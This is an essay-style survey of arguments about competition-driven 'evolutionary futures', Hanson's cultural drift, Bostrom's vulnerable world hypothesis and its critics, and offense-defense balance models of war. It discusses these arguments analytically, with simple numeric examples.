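Assadi calls this kind of unchosen future an evolutionary future, whether the outcome is good or bad. Not all competition leads to one. A country that holds elections or opens a market is using competition for a purpose. The worry is competition that nobody set up and nobody can stop.

Agriculture is the main historical example. Farming produces more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farmers came to outnumber foragers and tended to win when the two fought over land. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were worse fed and sicker than foragers. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi points out that it was not really a mistake, because nobody made the decision. A band could refuse to farm but could not stop its neighbors from farming. Agriculture eventually made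 modern medicine and wealth possible, although most farmers lived and died poor before either arrived.

A small growth advantage is enough to make a group the majority if it lasts. Suppose 1 percent of the world's communities give up art, holidays and scholarship, and the savings let them grow half a percent a year faster than the rest. Without conquering anybody, they would make up half the world after about 920 years and 99 percent after about 1,840.

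Competition seems weaker than this today, but Assadi suggests two reasons why that may not last. Most people now live far above subsistence and can keep habits that bring no advantage. If growth eventually reaches physical limits and population keeps rising, they will lose that freedom. Technology also changes so fast that no practice stays advantageous long enough to displace all the others. If technology stopped changing, the most competitive practices would have unlimited time to spread. Permanent stagnation in a divided world would therefore make an evolutionary future more likely.

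### Bostrom's remedy

Nick Bostrom described more extreme outcomes in his 2004 paper "The Future of Human Evolution". He imagined a time when minds could run on computers and copy themselves, so that successful traits would spread much faster than through childbirth. Competitors might hand over one mental task after another to specialized programs, until a thriving economy contained no one conscious. In a milder scenario, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except work. Humor, music and play may have survived in humans partly because they helped our ancestors attract mates and allies. If they no longer gave people such advantages, competition could eliminate them.

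Bostrom argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could change which traits are advantageous, for example by taxing beings that only work and copy themselves and subsidizing those that live in ways people value. A state that tried this alone would fall behind states that did not.

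A singleton can be a government, but in *What is a Singleton?* Bostrom says that one could also form if all advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, or if a moral code spread everywhere and included a rule that its followers favor one another, which would make it self-enforcing.

### Three conditions and how likely they are

Each of Assadi's three conditions for preventing such a future would be hard to meet.

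A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted, though it would have to last a very long time. Assadi notes that even a government that ruled for a million years before breaking up would have covered only a tiny fraction of the time left for life on Earth.

Strong multilateral coordination could do the same job without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit licenses, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for starting spots and moved one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves. States find this harder because they hide information and cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain. For example, two states might agree that one has a 60 percent chance of winning a war and divide the disputed land accordingly, but the favored state could then use its gains to demand more.

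Technology for checking or enforcing treaties might help, if rivals could trust it. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to hide malicious code in innocent-looking software for an imaginary disarmament inspection. The winning program could make an object with a very small amount of nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a state could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

A strong defensive advantage would let groups ignore their competitors. Foragers on the Andaman Islands may have kept their way of life because farmers could not yet reach them by sea. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, which would protect any surviving way of life. But a group would have to compete successfully until then without losing the values it meant to protect.

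If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions, its probability has a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If each of these probabilities is 50 percent, the bound is 12.5 percent. For the bound to be below 1 percent with three equal probabilities, each condition would need about a 79 percent chance of holding if the previous ones had failed. These figures assume that humanity survives. If there is a one in six chance of extinction first, the 12.5 percent bound falls to 10.4 percent.

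Assadi concludes that being very confident that humanity will choose its future requires being very confident that at least one of the three conditions will hold, but does not defend any particular estimate. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that competition will inevitably decide the future if all three conditions fail. Some religions and constitutions have lasted for centuries without obviously being the most competitive. If competition had only an even chance of deciding the future in that case, the bound would be half as high.

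An evolutionary future could leave people fairly content and still count as an existential catastrophe if it fell drastically short of the best possible future. Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, calls this possibility value erosion. The worst versions would be what Ord calls undesired dystopias.

### Hanson's case for more selection

Robin Hanson worries about nearly the opposite. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that humanity owes its success to natural selection among cultures. People copy the norms of those around them, and groups with useful norms outlast groups with harmful ones. This selection works only if there are enough different cultures, under enough pressure, for it to keep up with changes in their surroundings and in the norms themselves.

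Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. War, famine and disease often tested them, and neighbors soon replaced any that had harmful norms. Hanson thinks that nation-states first crushed these cultures into a few hundred national ones, and that a single worldwide elite culture now dominates those. Because of peace and wealth, cultures now rarely die. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who push for big cultural changes mostly unrelated to survival. Hanson calls the result cultural drift.

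Hanson exempts technology and business, where innovation is still fast, because one firm can try a new machine and abandon it if it fails. A person who is alone in breaking a norm about marriage or childrearing faces social penalties, so such norms change mainly when a whole culture changes. He compares these norms to the genetic features that define a species, which evolve faster when life is divided into many small species.

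A simple model illustrates how weaker selection could let a norm drift much further from the most useful one. Suppose that in each generation, random change shifts a norm by about one unit and selection removes 10 percent of its existing distance from the most useful norm. In the long run, the norm will typically be about 2.3 units away. If selection removes only 1 percent, the typical distance is about 7.1 units. With no selection, it keeps growing, reaching about 10 units after a hundred generations.

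Hanson suspects that some of the drift is not random but a return to inclinations that farming cultures once suppressed, with more leisure, travel and promiscuity, and less work, religion and childbearing. He finds it plausible that drift also contributes to mental illness, addiction, overly complex laws and overspending on medicine and education, but each of these has many other possible causes.

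Hanson's main evidence is low fertility, since healthy species do not normally decline in times of plenty. *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* lists nine ways old habits might now misfire. For example, contraception separates sex from childbearing, pensions replace children as security in old age, and the pursuit of status leads people to spend years in education. Any of these could lower fertility even if selection were as strong as ever. Hanson also claims that weak selection delays the correction, so a problem that once took 50 years to fix might now take 275. He got this ratio by asking five AI language models to guess it, so it adds no independent evidence.

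The geographic pattern is more persuasive. China, Iran, Italy and Brazil have very different governments and religions, yet all have too few births to maintain their populations. Fertility norms vary less across the world's almost two hundred sovereign states than one might expect. However, these four countries also share contraception, cities and long schooling, so similar fertility does not prove that they share a culture.

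### Objections to cultural drift

Hanson expects world population and the economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Insular communities such as the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews), who double in number about every twenty years, would then take over within a few centuries. At that pace, the two groups would grow from roughly 2.5 million members today to eight billion in about 230 years, if their children stayed and nothing else slowed their growth.

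A post on the forum LessWrong, *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, objects that this would be selection working properly, with a culture that has too few children giving way to one that has enough. It argues that only people who value the present culture would lose something, so it seems wrong to call this a threat to humanity as a whole. Hanson replied that he wants people to see that things they value are in danger, much as Romans who loved their culture should have wanted to prevent a Christian one from replacing it. He added that the fall of a worldwide culture would probably be very destructive.

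His reply makes the argument clearer but weaker, because it gives people today a reason to preserve what they value but no reason to think that selection favors it. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, by a writer who had interviewed Hanson, raises the further difficulty that, on his account, the wish to protect parts of a culture from natural selection is destroying that culture.

The same essay gives reasons to doubt that innovation would stop. Hanson relies on economic models, including one by Charles Jones, in which new ideas depend on the number of people looking for them. In a simple version, if population fell by 1 percent a year forever, all future generations together would do only as much research as today's population could do in a hundred years. But Jones says his results are not a forecast. The anthropologist Robert Boyd, a founder of the field of cultural evolution, thinks universities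 and other specialized institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could replace the missing researchers but doubts it will arrive in time, a view the essay describes as too pessimistic.

Even if Hanson is right about innovation, he does not forecast permanent stagnation. He expects the Amish and Haredim to build a new, rich world culture, which would then drift too. In Ord's terms, this would be a series of dark ages, unless one of the collapses did lasting damage.

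The theory behind the forecast is also unsettled. Nichols's *Cultural evolution* describes a survey in which members of the Cultural Evolution Society worried that their field has too little theory to support it. This is a reason to be cautious about any projection over several centuries, including the claim that competition will eventually eliminate whatever gives no advantage.

One remedy Hanson considers is dividing the world into many insular groups. This would restore variety, but he expects it to slow innovation greatly and to be hard to enforce. Europe's political division helped inventors partly because books and people crossed its borders. Hanson's groups, however, would have to block outside influences, or their children would join the world culture. A divided world may therefore have to choose between sharing ideas freely and keeping its cultures distinct. Another remedy he considers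 is a return of poverty, war and disease, which he acknowledges would be terrible.

### Fertility under both views

Assadi writes that fitness and moral desirability are different properties, and that it would be strange if they matched perfectly. Hanson points out that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. These claims are compatible, since survival is necessary for a good future but traits that help a group survive can also make its future worse.

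Bostrom and Hanson disagree more about who should correct the outcome. Bostrom wants a central agency to protect valuable traits that competition would punish. Hanson fears that such an agency's laws would rot, and his argument implies that its values would also drift, with no competitor to expose the error. He also thinks that the convergence of values, which Bostrom considers a possible route to a singleton, is part of what has gone wrong. Today's elite culture, as Hanson describes it, may combine the disadvantages of competition and central control, because it weakens competition between norms without enabling anyone to choose them deliberately.

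Suppose, for example, that 2.1 children per woman keep a population steady and that a generation lasts 30 years. Eight billion people would then become about 280 billion in 300 years if women everywhere had 3 children each, or about 280 million if they had 1.5.

Assadi and Bostrom see population growth as the danger. On their view, communities that want many children outgrow the rest until land and resources run short and most people live near subsistence, although nearly everyone would have preferred a smaller and richer population. No community can prevent this by limiting its own births, but a world authority could limit births everywhere.

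Hanson worries about a shrinking population, and a world authority could make that danger worse by keeping its population limit for too long. China began its one-child policy in 1980 and ended it only after 2015, by which time fertility had been too low to maintain the population for more than twenty years. Annual births have roughly halved since 2016, even though the government has encouraged people to have more children. The policy cannot fully explain this, because fertility is about as low in South Korea and Taiwan, which never had such a rule. But China's experience suggests that a government can find it easier to lower fertility than to raise it again.

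The two dangers could also follow one another. If high-fertility communities replace shrinking low-fertility cultures, the descendants of those communities could fill the world and bring back the poverty that Assadi describes. Hanson expects them to become rich and have fewer children instead. Even then, some communities would keep having large families, and those that lost the fewest children to the surrounding culture would grow fastest. Over many rounds, selection would favor communities that are good at keeping their children from leaving. Few people today would choose that trait as the basis of a civilization.

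## The vulnerable world argument for global governance

A single invention could devastate a divided world long before competition changed what its people want. Nick Bostrom bases his best-known case for stronger global governance on this possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray balls are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

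Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. To persuade other physicists not to publish, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. Students would eventually have worked it out anyway, and no government could have collected all the world's glass. Extortionists, people seeking revenge and the curious would have destroyed many cities.

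### From the urn to global governance

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization has sufficiently left the semi-anarchic default condition. A world in that condition has three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes what they are doing.
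- Limited capacity for global governance. There is no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when states' vital security interests are involved.
- Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Fifteen percent is now about 1.2 billion people, and it is more than twice the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the 1918 flu combined. World output fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression.

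A disaster on this scale need not be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors might rebuild. Bostrom chooses this threshold because people who dislike surveillance might accept some of it, and people who value national sovereignty might give some up, to avoid a disaster well short of extinction. The threshold is reasonable for most people, but a longtermist would hesitate to risk permanent tyranny to prevent a disaster that humanity could recover from.

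A vulnerable world is not doomed, and Bostrom considers several ways to protect it. Halting all technological development would require people everywhere to stop inventing, and he counts the resulting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. Governments and scientists could instead delay the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This could gain time, but it would not be enough if destruction remained easier than protection no matter how far technology advanced.

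Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk from weapons that are easy to make. Suppose devastation requires between one and 10,000 people willing to cause it, and each tenfold interval in that range is equally likely to contain the number required. Halving the number of such people prevents devastation only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one, which has a probability of about 7.5 percent. Bostrom similarly estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", his term for such people, would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

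The remaining options are much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. Bostrom argues that if governments wait for a clear danger before building them, it may be too late. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. If a blogger worked out how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon, governments might have only hours or days to respond. He concludes that the hypothesis gives people a reason to favor both, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability.

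### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the devastation | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups with unusual motives | Preventive policing, plus global governance if some states refuse to police |
| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful states with ordinary motives | Global governance |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Vast numbers of people, each doing slight damage | Global governance, usually with only ordinary law enforcement |
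| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Responsible people who misjudge a technology | More caution, and a way to restrain anyone less cautious |

Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million may belong to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million would be about 8,000 people. If each could destroy a city and the police stopped 99 percent of them, the world would still lose 80 cities. If each could make a virus that killed billions, the police would have to stop them all. Even if the police had a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each person, they would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of stopping all 8,000.

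Bostrom describes one form such policing might take, which he deliberately gives the Orwellian name "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software checks the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers can send police to investigate. With a virus of this kind, one state that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger all the others, so policing would not be enough without some authority over states.

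Bostrom imagines a worse version of global warming, in which greenhouse gases heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. No single polluter has much effect, but each has a reason to keep polluting. He also imagines an action that saves people a small share of their income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 percent would tempt half the population. Intensive surveillance is mostly unnecessary in these cases because governments can punish polluters afterward, and a few evaders do little harm. The harder problem is getting enough states to adopt rules against polluting.

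Strangelets are hypothetical particles that could turn ordinary matter into "strange matter". In the fourth example, a physics experiment starts this process and destroys the Earth. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but the calculation could contain a hidden mistake. A world government that trusted these physicists would also run the experiment.

### Why a state might strike first

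By the mid-1960s, both superpowers had enough well-protected nuclear weapons, many of them on submarines, to retaliate after an attack. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track, one explosion could destroy other warheads over a much larger area, and missile launches were very hard to detect. In that world, the side that struck first could have escaped mostly unharmed.

Suppose a government rates being attacked as a loss of 100, attacking first as a loss of 10 and peace as no loss. If there is a probability *p* that its rival is about to attack, the expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, so attacking first is better whenever *p* is above 10 percent. The rival can make the same calculation, so each government has a reason to attack if it suspects that the other is suspicious enough, even if both prefer peace. When both sides can retaliate, attacking first also leads to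 a loss of 100, and neither can gain from it.

The real Cold War may have come closer to this than people realized. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying that the United States once knew exactly where Soviet missile submarines were. Scholars disagree about how much luck was involved in avoiding nuclear war. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate by Lundgren, based on near misses, that the chance of avoiding it was below 50 percent, but Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller held that the risk was always very low.

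Better policing within each state would not remove the incentive to strike first, and might make wars worse. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their citizens. A global authority could order states to dismantle the weapons and send its own inspectors to check, or keep its own arsenal in case a state tried to rebuild. Changing motives is also more promising here than with easy nukes, because only a few governments would have to change theirs. The same weapons would cause much less alarm if their owners felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

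### Castle Bravissimo

In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because scientists had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. The Manhattan Project had earlier calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom uses the name Castle Bravissimo for an imaginary history in which that calculation was wrong and the first nuclear test ended life on Earth.

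He then changes the story so that the danger is known in advance. Scientists find a 1 percent chance that a test will ignite the atmosphere and need another ten years of study to find out whether it would. The project's leaders would presumably want everyone to wait. But Hitler might not, and the leaders might decide that a 1 percent chance of destroying the world was better than letting Nazi Germany be the only country with the bomb.

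Suppose Allied leaders rate the end of the world as a loss of 100 and a German monopoly as a loss of 50. Testing has a 1 percent chance of ending the world, so its average loss is 1. If they wait and Germany tests first, they face the same 1 percent risk and, if the world survives, the monopoly, for an average loss of 50.5. Testing is then the better choice if Germany has more than about a 2 percent chance of testing first. German leaders with similar fears could reach the same conclusion about the Allies.

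The result depends heavily on how bad the leaders think extinction is. If they consider it 10,000 times worse than a German monopoly, they should test only if they are about 99 percent sure that Germany would otherwise run the test itself. Rivalry makes the gamble look acceptable mainly to leaders who care about winning nearly as much as humanity's survival.

Bostrom groups this version with the safe first strike because in both, powerful states have an incentive to do something that could devastate civilization, although here the devastation is only a risk. If a fully coordinated world would also have gone ahead after weighing the danger, the disaster would instead fall into the same category as the strangelet scenario. He adds that a race to develop superintelligent machines could present the same choice, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

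### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the world is vulnerable, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is not. He gives no verdict on whether stronger surveillance and global governance would be good overall. He says almost nothing about their disadvantages, partly because he thinks people already know them well. The powers he asks for are narrow and cover only the most dangerous activities.

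Bostrom acknowledges that a world government would create a single point of failure. If an extreme ideology or a special interest took control, the regime might never allow the experiments that could expose its mistakes. Building a surveillance system and leaving it unused would also be risky, because a later ruler could switch it on. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent groups to consent before the system can operate. He also argues that a careful project in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one during a crisis.

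### Would faster progress bring antidotes?

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay for a contest inviting criticism of effective altruism, Maxwell Tabarrok replies that free and rapid invention may be safer than a world authority. He observes that many dangerous technologies have antidotes. For example, cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could defeat an engineered virus. Suppose an urn contains one black ball, which stands for a dangerous technology, and one white ball, which stands for its antidote. Someone who draws one ball at a time has a 50 percent chance of getting the black ball first, but someone who draws both together is safe. Tabarrok concludes that antidotes are more likely to arrive in time if more people are inventing at once.

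Faster progress could also shorten the time between the arrival of a dangerous technology and the arrival of a defense against it. Suppose the technology will arrive in 20 years and the defense in 30, with a 5 percent chance of devastation in each year between them. The total risk is about 40 percent. If progress were twice as fast, they would arrive in 10 and 15 years, and the risk would fall to about 23 percent.

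Readers of the essay objected that an antidote protects nobody until people have deployed it. A vaccine has to reach people all over the world, while an attacker may need to release a virus only once. If deployment took ten years at either speed of progress, the risk in the example would be 64 percent with normal progress and 54 percent with fast progress, so speed would still help, but less. If faster progress also put the virus into more hands and raised the yearly risk from 5 to 8 percent, the total would be 71 percent, higher than with normal progress. Tabarrok answered that an antidote should count only if it is cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger when both arrive together. But this stricter definition makes it harder to assume, as he does, that every dangerous invention has an antidote.

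One of Tabarrok's own calculations shows how much depends on having enough antidotes. He estimates how many inventions people have made without disaster to put an upper limit on the danger of each one. If they have made a billion, each could have had about a 1 in 1.4 billion chance of being a black ball, and people would still have had about an even chance of avoiding one. Tabarrok thinks people might make 3 billion inventions a year two centuries from now. At the same risk per invention, they would have about a 12 percent chance of getting through one such year. He notes that a civilization that had come that far would have evidence that the true risk was lower, but even at a lower risk, faster invention without enough antidotes would bring black balls sooner.

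Tabarrok also doubts that regulators can tell dangerous technologies from beneficial ones. For example, a cheaper method of enriching uranium with lasers could help make either electricity or bombs. If an international body banned it, companies building peaceful reactors would probably obey, while governments that wanted weapons might not. The ban could slow the useful applications more than the dangerous ones. This is a good objection to a treaty that states can ignore, but it applies less to a world authority able to inspect every country.

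### What a government might do with such power

Tabarrok's other main argument is that states have caused the human-made disasters that came closest to Bostrom's threshold. He says the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 percent of Cambodia's. A world government would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have reasons to crush dissent and find scapegoats. Like the totalitarian regimes Caplan describes, it might also block harmless inventions to stay in control.

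Tabarrok expects a global government to look for black balls itself. It would want better weapons and surveillance than its subjects had, and it might prevent independent researchers from developing antidotes. The arsenal Bostrom suggests a global authority could keep would be an early example. A government might be more careful with such weapons if no rival had them, but only as long as it never had to fight a rebellion.

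Even a well-meaning government might not use its power well. Tabarrok points out that states subsidize fossil fuels and wasteful farming although nothing forces them to, because the small groups that benefit lobby harder than the many people who pay. This objection seems stronger for worse global warming than for an engineered virus, because a minister can profit from a subsidy and leave the cost to others, but could be killed by the virus. Tabarrok also accepts that more moderate international policing of the most dangerous technologies could reduce risk, and he prefers funding useful inventions to banning harmful ones.

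Tabarrok wrote that if Bostrom was right, even a small chance of a vulnerable world would require monitoring everyone on Earth. Several readers thought this overstated what Bostrom recommends. Bostrom claims only that there is a reason for stronger surveillance, and that this reason is weak if the hypothesis is improbable. Tabarrok admitted that his wording was careless, but pointed out that the policy summary in Bostrom's paper describes worldwide real-time surveillance as necessary for a general ability to handle inventions that let individuals kill hundreds of millions. His critics are right that Bostrom never says this general ability would be worth its drawbacks.

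A reader observed that if vaccines could stop a virus in time, the virus would not be a black ball, since a black ball devastates civilization by default. Tabarrok replied that this makes surveillance necessary by definition. Neither he nor Bostrom can say how many technologies would actually be so dangerous that no ordinary protection could work in time.

### Is there evidence of a vulnerable world?

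Robin Hanson responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper in a 2018 Overcoming Bias post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He accepts that people should look for new reasons to want more governance, but thinks they should look equally hard for new reasons to want less, such as his own arguments about rot and collective suicide. Legal scholars warn that extreme cases make bad law, and he worries that unlikely catastrophes could similarly make bad policy. People can always imagine both a disaster that only a world government could prevent and one that only a world government could cause.

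Hanson also challenges the popular belief that small groups are becoming more destructive. Nobody had shown him data with such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who had looked for such a trend and found no strong one in the damage done by small actors. This is useful evidence against a gradual increase, at least up to 2018. But a black ball could appear without any earlier trend, because the damage people have done with old weapons is weak evidence about a weapon that nobody has invented.

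In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet whose civilization could overlook such a danger. The planet has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and anyone who learned enough chemistry to make some oxygen and a strong spark could set the sands alight across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry.

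The example also weakens the common argument that easy ways to destroy the world cannot exist because one would already have happened by accident. Accidents have produced very few of the possible arrangements of matter, but a scientist who understands the principles can search for a dangerous one directly. Nielsen calculates that electricity containing as much energy as a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000, so the energy itself is not what makes nuclear bombs hard to build.

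Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make such destruction nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or governance. He treats the two as ends of a range of possibilities. They are hard to test because they concern every technology people might ever invent, and how dangerous a technology is depends on what else exists. For example, a virus is less dangerous where people are already immune to it.

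Nielsen takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously but is very reluctant to accept constant surveillance. He asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while giving strong guarantees of liberty and privacy. He sees much room for improvement because existing surveillance systems often have little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among organizations with different motives. These guarantees would be hardest to maintain under a world government, because no independent power could enforce them if the government broke them.

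### Would a unified order be safer?

It is possible to accept that a fragmented world is dangerous and still doubt that a unified one would be safer. Let *v* be the probability that the world is vulnerable, *d* the chance of devastation if it is vulnerable and fragmented, and *u* the chance if it is vulnerable and unified. Let *t* be the additional chance that a unified order causes a comparable disaster of its own. If other risks are the same in both worlds, unification reduces the danger roughly when

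*t* < *v*(*d* − *u*)

If *v* is 20 percent, *d* is 90 percent and *u* is 30 percent, unification is safer when *t* is below 12 percent. If *v* is only 5 percent, *t* has to be below 3 percent. Bostrom's hypothesis implies a high *d*, and he argues that effective policing and governance would make *u* low for most vulnerabilities. He leaves others to estimate *t*, the number Tabarrok and Hanson worry about most.

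For someone who counts only permanent losses, the 12 percent limit would fall to 1.2 percent if humanity could recover from nine out of ten devastations but never from the tyranny that a unified order might bring.

Uniting the world politically is also different from leaving the semi-anarchic default condition. A world state with weak police would still be vulnerable to easy nukes, while two hundred sovereign states that all had excellent police might be safe from them but still have reasons to strike one another first.

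Castle Bravissimo is the clearest case for unification, because a secure world authority could have spent ten years checking the calculation without fearing that Germany would test first. But if that authority had been losing a war against rebels, and its generals had believed the bomb would save them, they too might have thought a 1 percent risk was worth taking.

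## How the balance between attack and defense decides what fragmentation costs

If one soldier behind a wall can hold off ten attackers, a country of five million people can live safely next to a country of forty million. If one attacker can defeat ten defenders, neither country is safe, and each has a reason to strike first. Division into the same number of states does little harm in the first case but could be ruinous in the second, so the argument over unification depends heavily on the offense-defense balance.

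### Jervis's four worlds

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that two variables determine how badly peaceful states threaten one another. The first is whether attack or defense has the advantage. Attack has it when destroying an enemy's army and taking its land is easier than protecting one's own. The second is whether other states can tell preparations for defense from preparations for attack.

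Suppose one country buys weapons worth $100 million, and its neighbor can cancel the threat by spending $50 million. If the neighbor could also use its new weapons to attack, the first country replies with $25 million, the neighbor with $12.5 million, and so on, until the race ends after the two have spent about $200 million. If it instead takes $1.50 to cancel each dollar of weapons, the replies are $150 million, $225 million and $338 million, and the race continues until one country runs out of money. But if the neighbor spends its $50 million on fortresses, which it cannot use to attack, the first country has no reason to reply.

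Together the two variables produce four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states have to behave like aggressors, and crises easily turn into wars. | Arming still alarms the neighbors, but peaceful states can usually all be secure at once. |
| **Preparations look different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, and aggressors give themselves away, but aggression can still succeed. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors give warning. |

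Jervis thinks that most of history belongs in the top right box, because fortifications usually favored defenders but armies also had mobile guns. Europe before 1914 came closest to the top left because its leaders expected a short war that would reward whoever attacked, when in fact trenches and machine guns gave defenders an enormous advantage. He argues that if they had understood their own weapons, Europe would have been in the bottom right box. States can therefore face the dangers of a world that favors attack just because they mistakenly believe they live in one.

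Anarchy would matter much less if every state were a self-sufficient island, because a small army and some shore defenses would keep most of them safe. But real states often have interests beyond their borders. After the First World War, France promised to protect allies in Eastern Europe, which it could do only if it could invade Germany. An army able to do that threatened Germany even if France wanted only peace.

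Jervis also notes that states unable to conquer one another would still have trouble providing collective goods. Border defenses would not stop a neighbor's greenhouse gases or a virus made in a laboratory abroad. A strong advantage for defense would also protect tyrannies. Foreign armies could not have destroyed Nazi Germany if every border had been impregnable.

### Cheap to defend but dangerous to wait

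The phrase "offense has the advantage" can mean that attacking costs less than defending, or that the side that attacks first benefits from doing so. Jervis separates these meanings because relative cost mainly affects arms races, while first-strike advantage mainly affects what happens in a crisis.

Suppose two countries have cheap border forts that can stop an army ten times the size of their garrisons. Defense is far cheaper than attack, so neither country needs a large army. But the forts stand empty in peacetime, and soldiers need three days to reach them. In a crisis, an army that marches at once will find the other side's forts empty. Each government knows this, so a false rumor of mobilization could start a war that neither wants.

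Attack can also be easy when striking first gains nothing. If two countries have nuclear missiles on submarines that nobody can find, neither can protect its cities, and neither can disarm the other by striking first.

In 1914 the armies and navies of the same countries faced different incentives. Each army expected to gain by moving before its enemy had mobilized, so it rushed to attack. The navies knew that an attacker would suffer heavy losses from submarines, mines and coastal guns, so they prepared to defend themselves. A treaty that made surprise attacks harder, for example by keeping forts garrisoned, could prevent some wars without making any weapon more expensive.

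### When larger armies make attack easier

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, set first-strike advantage aside and ask how relative cost changes as both sides spend more. They start from a contest success function, which gives the success an attacker can expect from any pair of investments:

E[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*)

*A* is the attacker's investment, *D* is the defender's, and *S* measures success, for example by the land an attacker takes or the number of soldiers it gets across a border. Their main measure of the balance, ratio-for-success, compares the defender's investment with the smallest investment that would give the attacker some chosen level of success, *S*\*:

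*R*(*D*) = *D* / (smallest *A* for which *F*(*A*, *D*) = *S*\*)

If an attacker needs $3 million to defeat defenses worth $1 million, the ratio of defense to attack investment is one third. A higher ratio means an easier attack. A second measure, success-from-a-ratio, is how well the attacker would do if the ratio of the two investments were fixed.

Some earlier definitions treated the ratio of attacking to defending investment as a constant. If it were three to one, $6 million spent on attack would be just enough to defeat $2 million spent on defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a border wall to show why this can be wrong. If a wall costs $1 million a kilometer and the border is 100 kilometers long, $50 million protects only half of it, and an invader can go around the wall. The next $50 million closes the gap, so it adds far more protection than the first. France's Maginot Line did not cover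 the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army came through Belgium. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have fared notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

Their model of an invasion can quantify this. Suppose the border has ten passes, each with room for 10,000 soldiers from either side. Every defender in a pass eliminates two attackers. The defenders do not know where the attack will come, so they spread out evenly, while the attackers concentrate in as few passes as they can.

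| Defenders | Soldiers an equally large army gets through | Attackers needed to get 10,000 through | Ratio-for-success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 14,000 | 0.71 |
| 20,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 | 1.11 |
| 30,000 | 12,000 | 28,000 | 1.07 |
| 40,000 | 8,000 | 50,000 | 0.80 |
| 50,000 | 0 | No number is enough | 0 |

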